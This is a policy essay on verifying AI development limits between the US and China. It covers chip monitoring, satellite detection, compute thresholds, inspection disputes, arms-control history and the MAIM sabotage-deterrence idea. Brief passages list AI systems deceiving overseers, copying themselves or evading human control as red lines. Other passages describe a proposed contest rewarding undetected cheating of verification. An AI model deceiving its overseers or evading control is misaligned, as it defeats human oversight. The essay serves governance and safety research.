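Engineers have begun testing ways to check what chips do. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes two projects from mid-2026. Amodo is building a pilot that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes some of their work. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team then tries to defeat that equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes. A rack is tiny compared with a frontier cluster, but adversarial tests like Lucid's produce the evidence that matters most for a treaty.

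The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, wants much more work on technical AI verification. It counts barely 50 people in the world working on the problem, and calls that count optimistic. It proposes a consortium of government and industry that would provide test hardware and eventually build a fully verifiable data center. The consortium would also run a contest in which each team gets a small computing cluster and signs mock agreements with the others. Teams would win prizes for cheating without being caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. IFP warns that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centers down.

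### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find AI sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts. That is roughly the power draw of a site with 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, and a site that large has cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. This threshold is based on one open study, by Joshua Clymer, whose classifier found every facility in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But at a tenth of that size, a site's cooling equipment looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's, so satellite images alone are unlikely to show whether a building is an AI site.

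Public records also leave most chips unlocated. Epoch AI, a research group, has located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. An inspectorate could do better, since Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. Epoch also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster would then have roughly a million chips at most, though the unaccounted-for chips aren't evidence that one exists. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but they think a site near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

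If tracking new chips works, the search for old ones has to succeed only once, at the start of the agreement, because a hidden site could not grow afterwards. The remaining risk depends on how much computing a hidden site can do. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, so a site with 10,000 of them at 40% use would perform about 4 × 10^18 a second. It would take about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations and 290 days to reach 10^26.

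A lower cap is therefore much harder to check. ControlAI's plan would forbid training runs above 10^27 operations, a limit this site would need almost eight years to reach. The MIRI draft would set the limit at 10^24, which the site could reach in three days. Even 1,000 chips, too few for satellites to find reliably, could reach it in a month.

### The shrinking training run

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A hidden site with 10,000 chips could complete a training run of that size in less than ten months, but its engineers would also need Anthropic's methods and data to produce a comparable model.

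The time required keeps falling as algorithms become more efficient. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months, so a run that would take the hidden site 290 days today would take 29 days by early 2028. An agreement that restricted large experiments would presumably slow this trend, but nobody knows by how much.

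The day after Anthropic's disclosure, a commentator on the forum LessWrong called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute (backslashN, in *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the strongest may have used more compute, and that what matters is how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. That is a fair objection to reading too much into a single figure, but it makes a difference of perhaps a year or two if efficiency keeps rising at close to the present rate.

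Decentralized training can make large training runs harder to detect by satellite. Chips in a training run normally exchange so much data that they need fast connections at one site. Methods that need less communication let a developer spread a run over several sites, each of which may be too small for satellites to identify. Tracking chips would still help, and a project with many sites has more staff who might reveal it.

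Research is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those innovations with computing capacity equivalent to fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements help only at scale. A ban on large training runs would therefore still let researchers develop many ideas, but would make it hard to tell which ones work at scale.

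### Lower thresholds and watched researchers

An agreement could lower its threshold as methods improve. Anthropic has recommended a similar change for domestic regulation. According to IT之家, the company has favored lowering the threshold for large-developer rules from 10^26 to 10^25 operations since June. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

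A lower threshold would give an international inspectorate many more sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s. Most of the additional sites would have nothing to do with frontier AI.

Another option is to limit capability directly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), discusses a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki for common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Better methods could not weaken such a limit in the same way, because loss measures the result of training instead of the effort. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in later training. Inspectors would also have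 to be sure they were testing the developer's best model.

Monitoring research would address the problem closer to its source. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and lists 28 measures for checking a research ban, some of which states already use for other purposes. American regulators, for example, have stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Other measures are far more intrusive, including monitoring software on researchers' work devices, review of papers before publication, and sting operations. Scher accepts that some of the measures may prove undesirable. He guesses that a legal ban by itself would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. AI systems are also taking over more of the research. People object less to monitoring these systems than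 to monitoring scientists, but copies of an AI system are much harder to find than scientists are.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while governments prepare defenses against what those systems can do. If the defenses took longer than expected, states could restrict chip production to slow the growth of computing power, or limit the large experiments used to improve algorithms. Both measures would be costly and would need their own verification.

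## What can restraint achieve if one side refuses inspection?

Inspectors can read a chip's logs, tap a network or question researchers only if the host government lets them in. A government may refuse because it intends to cheat, but one that is keeping its promise may also refuse because inspectors would learn much more than whether it complies.

### Why an honest state might refuse

Iraq is the best-known example. Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow it. The obstruction left other governments unconvinced that the programs had stopped, and it contributed to the 2003 war.

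Coe and Vaynman explain such cases with a model in which one state could secretly arm and another wants proof that it hasn't. In each period, a secret program costs k and has a chance λ of producing the weapon, which is worth G to the cheater. The other state rewards compliance out of S, the value that both states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. It withdraws the reward if the weapon appears, or if monitoring reveals the program first, which happens with probability τ. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state complies if

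(λ + (1 − λ) × τ) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 5, G is 20 and k is 0.5. Monitoring then needs at least a 22% chance of catching a secret program in each period. If the weapon's value, G, is 40 instead of 20, the required chance rises to 67%. A government that expects advanced AI to bring lasting dominance therefore needs much closer monitoring of its rival.

In the model, monitoring also has an upper limit. Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons learn how to attack it, and with enough access the monitoring state would gain more from exploiting that knowledge than from honoring the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if some level of access is enough to prove compliance and still safe for the host. If inspections did not create this security risk, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

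Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not trust limits on Germany without inspection. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered arms that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

AI fits this pattern badly. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe study how arms control suffers when a technology has both civilian and military uses. A large computing cluster is easy to see, but it may serve customers, train a new model and analyze intelligence. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a state more if it is generally secretive or keeps other secrets at the inspected sites. By that reasoning, Beijing has more to lose, though American developers would also expose some of the world's most valuable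 trade secrets.

### When better monitoring makes a deal harder

Daley argues that AI makes the conflict worse, because the tools that detect a forbidden training run can also infer other things from the same data. Regular reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage records could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. The inspected state also has to consider what future systems might extract from data its rival has stored.

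An inspected state that fears spying restricts what it hands over, so the other side is less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which makes the inspected state more worried about spying. A technically stronger monitor can therefore make agreement harder to reach.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis reduces both the access a monitor needs and the access a host can safely allow. A deal becomes harder only if the access a host can safely allow falls faster. Daley gives good reasons to fear this but no measurements.

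One response is to design checks that reveal almost nothing beyond what they are checking. A state could use the cryptographic methods that Lawfare describes, rather than a secured computer, to prove that it ran the right program on the right data while showing only the result. Daley wants a similar property, which he calls "filterability", and cites early work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. But a proof limits only what the proof itself reveals, and an intelligence agency can still combine the result with satellite images, power use and hiring records.

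### What Beijing and Washington have said

Chinese leaders talk far more about controlling AI than about inspection. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, and for AI to stay under human control. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that Beijing had still not published clear objectives for the new dialogue. The dispute over suspected back doors in Nvidia chips suggests that Beijing would resist monitoring hardware from an American supplier. But China does not reject inspection in principle. As a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has admitted international inspectors to its chemical plants since the 1990s.

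Some Chinese scholars want verification. Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that trust doesn't have to come first, since Cold War arms control did without it. Dong proposes third-party tests and tamper-evident records that expose neither model weights nor trade secrets. Dong also criticizes American standards, which he or she thinks Washington uses to protect its own firms, and therefore insists that both countries design the checks together.

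Chinese and Western scientists have jointly endorsed verification at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in 2023. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a meeting in Beijing, would forbid systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their overseers about any of this. Governments would register large training runs within their borders, and each country's access to world markets would depend on its rules passing an international audit.

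The scientists went further that September in Venice, where IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for research into methods that would let states check one another's declarations of large training runs, possibly with mechanisms on the chips. The signatories included Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. All three now help lead China's AI safety institute, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Their signatures show that the idea has support close to the Chinese government but do not commit the government to anything.

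Participants at a July 2025 meeting in Shanghai called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate verification (IDAIS, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*). The 2026 London meeting focused on criminals and terrorists who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). Governments can cooperate against such groups without opening their own laboratories to each other.

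The most detailed joint work so far is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper published on November 24, 2026, which Chinese and Western authors wrote for the Safe AI Forum, the organizer of the IDAIS meetings. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) consider how to turn broad safety goals into claims that someone can check, and discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They present this as preparation, and write that arrangements both countries could accept will need more research, testing and contact with the authorities.

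American officials have said even less about letting anyone inspect their own country. Kevin Werbach, writing for Perry World House, describes the Trump administration as "aggressively dismissing global governance for AI". The longer American record is mixed. In 1987, as the Soviet Union became willing to accept intrusive missile inspections, the United States backed away from its own demand to inspect any site, partly because American agencies and contractors did not want Soviet visitors. The two countries agreed to inspect listed sites instead. The United States also admits inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that threatens national security. Either country could therefore refuse inspection of its AI development.

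### Matching steps without a treaty

Governments that cannot agree on inspections can still restrain themselves and invite the other side to follow. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar measures. Without a treaty or inspections, both countries withdrew thousands of warheads from service.

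American officials later accused Russia of failing to carry out all its promises, and because the promises were not verified, no inspection record exists to settle the matter. But by then the danger that had worried Bush most was over. A coup against Gorbachev had failed in August 1991, and the Soviet Union was breaking up with tactical nuclear warheads scattered across several of its republics. By the middle of 1992, those warheads were back in Russia.

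The halt in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 also rested on matching promises, and it collapsed. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the West did. France, which had never joined the halt, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. In August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing and began a large series within days. The United States returned to underground testing two weeks later.

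The Soviet Union ended the moratorium openly, so better detection of explosions would not have saved it. The United States had missed the Soviet preparations, which allowed Moscow to start a long series of tests while the Americans were less ready. An equivalent failure in AI would be to overlook a government that observed a pause while assembling the chips, data and staff for a very large training run.

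The two cases differ mainly in what each country wanted. In 1991, relations were improving and short-range warheads had become a liability, especially for a Soviet government that might lose control of them. A violation would also have mattered little, since both countries kept thousands of larger weapons. In 1961, relations were deteriorating, both militaries still wanted to test new designs, and each feared that the other would learn more from the next round of tests.

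*Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) recounts that during the 1990s many former supporters of binding treaties came to think that voluntary measures and joint projects to reduce nuclear dangers would work faster. These methods suited a period when US officials worried more about weapons spreading to others than about a Russian attack.

A cap on frontier training looks more like the test moratorium, because both governments want what they would be giving up. Reciprocal steps could still be useful if they were short and easy to reverse. In Gan's model, a leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower catches up, so Washington could try a brief pause without losing its lead. It would also need a way to see whether Beijing had responded. Satellites can show that construction at a large data center has stopped, but not that engineers inside another one have stopped training.

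### Signals and small steps

A state can try to make its promise believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their subject is restraint in using AI, and they leave limits on building it aside. They compare four kinds of costly signal:

| Signal | How it works | Why it may fail |
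|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise makes it costly to break one's word | A dominant state may stop caring about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | The state pays now, whatever it does later | An aggressive state would pay too, to avoid an attack before it is ready |
| Installment cost | The state pays over time, whatever it does | An aggressive state would again pay and wait |
| Reducible cost | The state puts assets in escrow and recovers them if it keeps its promise | Dominance could be worth more than any assets it put up |

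Two problems recur in the table. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem. A penalty that restrains the United States today might not restrain it once it has overwhelming AI, much as a billion-dollar deposit would matter little in a vastly richer economy. The second is the type shift problem. Even if rivals believe the present government has good intentions, a later president may not share them, and the same leaders may change their minds once domination is within reach.

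The United States could instead try to make the forbidden act impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Developers cannot yet make refusals reliable, and someone with access to a model's weights can remove them cheaply. This is the most convincing signal, but it needs much of the verification that signals were meant to replace, because rivals would have to confirm that the known systems work as promised and that no secret ones exist.

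Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic conditions, in which rivals doubt that AI will bring decisive power or that America would abuse it. Several weak signals together might then keep a frightened government from attacking. Persuading that government to stop its own AI program would take much more. But a limit on building, unlike a promise about future intentions, can produce physical evidence. A government that dismantled a large data center would visibly give something up, although its rival would still wonder about sites it could not see.

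Confidence-building measures require less. Xiao proposes that each government name emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, because a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack and leave officials little time to tell the difference. Contact points would also help with another problem Xiao describes, that companies and universities have most of the expertise while governments have the authority to act. The AI incident channel that the two governments agreed to open during Xi's September visit is one such measure. A few days earlier, when the channel was still a proposal, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that some experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations of AI theft.

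These measures can work without inspection because both countries lose if an accident turns into a conflict. The design by Godek and Elmgren also includes consultation and review after each incident, which would give each government a chance to ask what the other had left out. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has no such procedure.

Daley considers an arrangement between a hotline and a cap, in which each country warns the other before large training runs but may still carry them out. This is attractive if neither side expects a small lead to last, but a leader that thinks its advantage could become permanent has little reason to give the warning.

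Technical exchange also carries risks. The Carnegie Endowment recommends sharing ways to test whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that developers could also use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Safety research into how models work internally has in a few cases led to more efficient designs. A later RAND paper, *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), proposes five lines of effort to keep options open for cooperation, on the premise that this serves American interests whether or not a deal follows. Such preparation restrains neither country now, but it could help them reach an agreement sooner if an accident suddenly made both governments want one.

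### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an analogue of nuclear deterrence that doesn't rely on promises. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run, move on to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and bomb the facilities as a last resort. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to make the attempt. Hendrycks and his coauthors think the major powers are already roughly in this position, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to defend.

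MAIM requires monitoring, though not the consent of the side being monitored. A rival has to find the other side's project, recognize it as a bid for dominance, and disable it in time. If it managed each step 70% of the time, the failures would compound and it would stop only 34% of attempts. In Gan's example, a breakout stops being worthwhile when it fails about 32% of the time, so even this fairly capable rival would barely deter one. Gan's figures describe cheating during a joint pause and apply only roughly here.

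Recognizing a dangerous training run may be the hardest step. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a dangerous run can look like ordinary commercial work until late in the process. AI that improves its own successors could also advance quickly inside data centers that a rival has watched for years. Daley similarly argues that detection under an agreement comes too late if the developer has already trained and copied the model. Sabotaging the data center would then achieve little.

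A state that worries about acting too late has reason to act early, on weaker evidence. It might attack a harmless project, or its target might answer a cyberattack with missiles. Patell and Guest warn that a government facing what it saw as a threat to its survival might accept even the risk of nuclear war. They note that analysts disagree widely about how likely preventive attacks are, with Hendrycks and his coauthors near the high end. If such attacks are unlikely, MAIM deters poorly, and if they are likely, it is very dangerous.

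Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended deterrence against its critics later in 2025. Patell and Guest quote their claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". On this view, a state that gives up the option of sabotage can rely only on its rival's goodwill, so a risky threat is better than none. Patell and Guest object that the argument overlooks ways of building trust. But their own doubts about costly signals give Hendrycks and Khoja some support in the extreme case, where one country is certain to gain overwhelming power.

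A defender of MAIM can also answer that the possibility of detection is enough to deter Beijing from a secret project, since thousands of engineers, suppliers and officials would be in a position to leak. This argument is reasonable for an enormous project but becomes weaker as the necessary training runs shrink. MAIM would then benefit from the same declarations and inspections as a treaty, and Hendrycks and his coauthors favor more transparency between rivals to prevent mistakes.

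Other analysts want stability without the threat of attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience instead of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) focus mainly on resilience and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, and do not try to slow AI progress. A country can strengthen its own networks and defenses without its rival's permission. Doing so would make a rival's breakout less decisive and give the country more time to respond, but it would not limit what either country could build.
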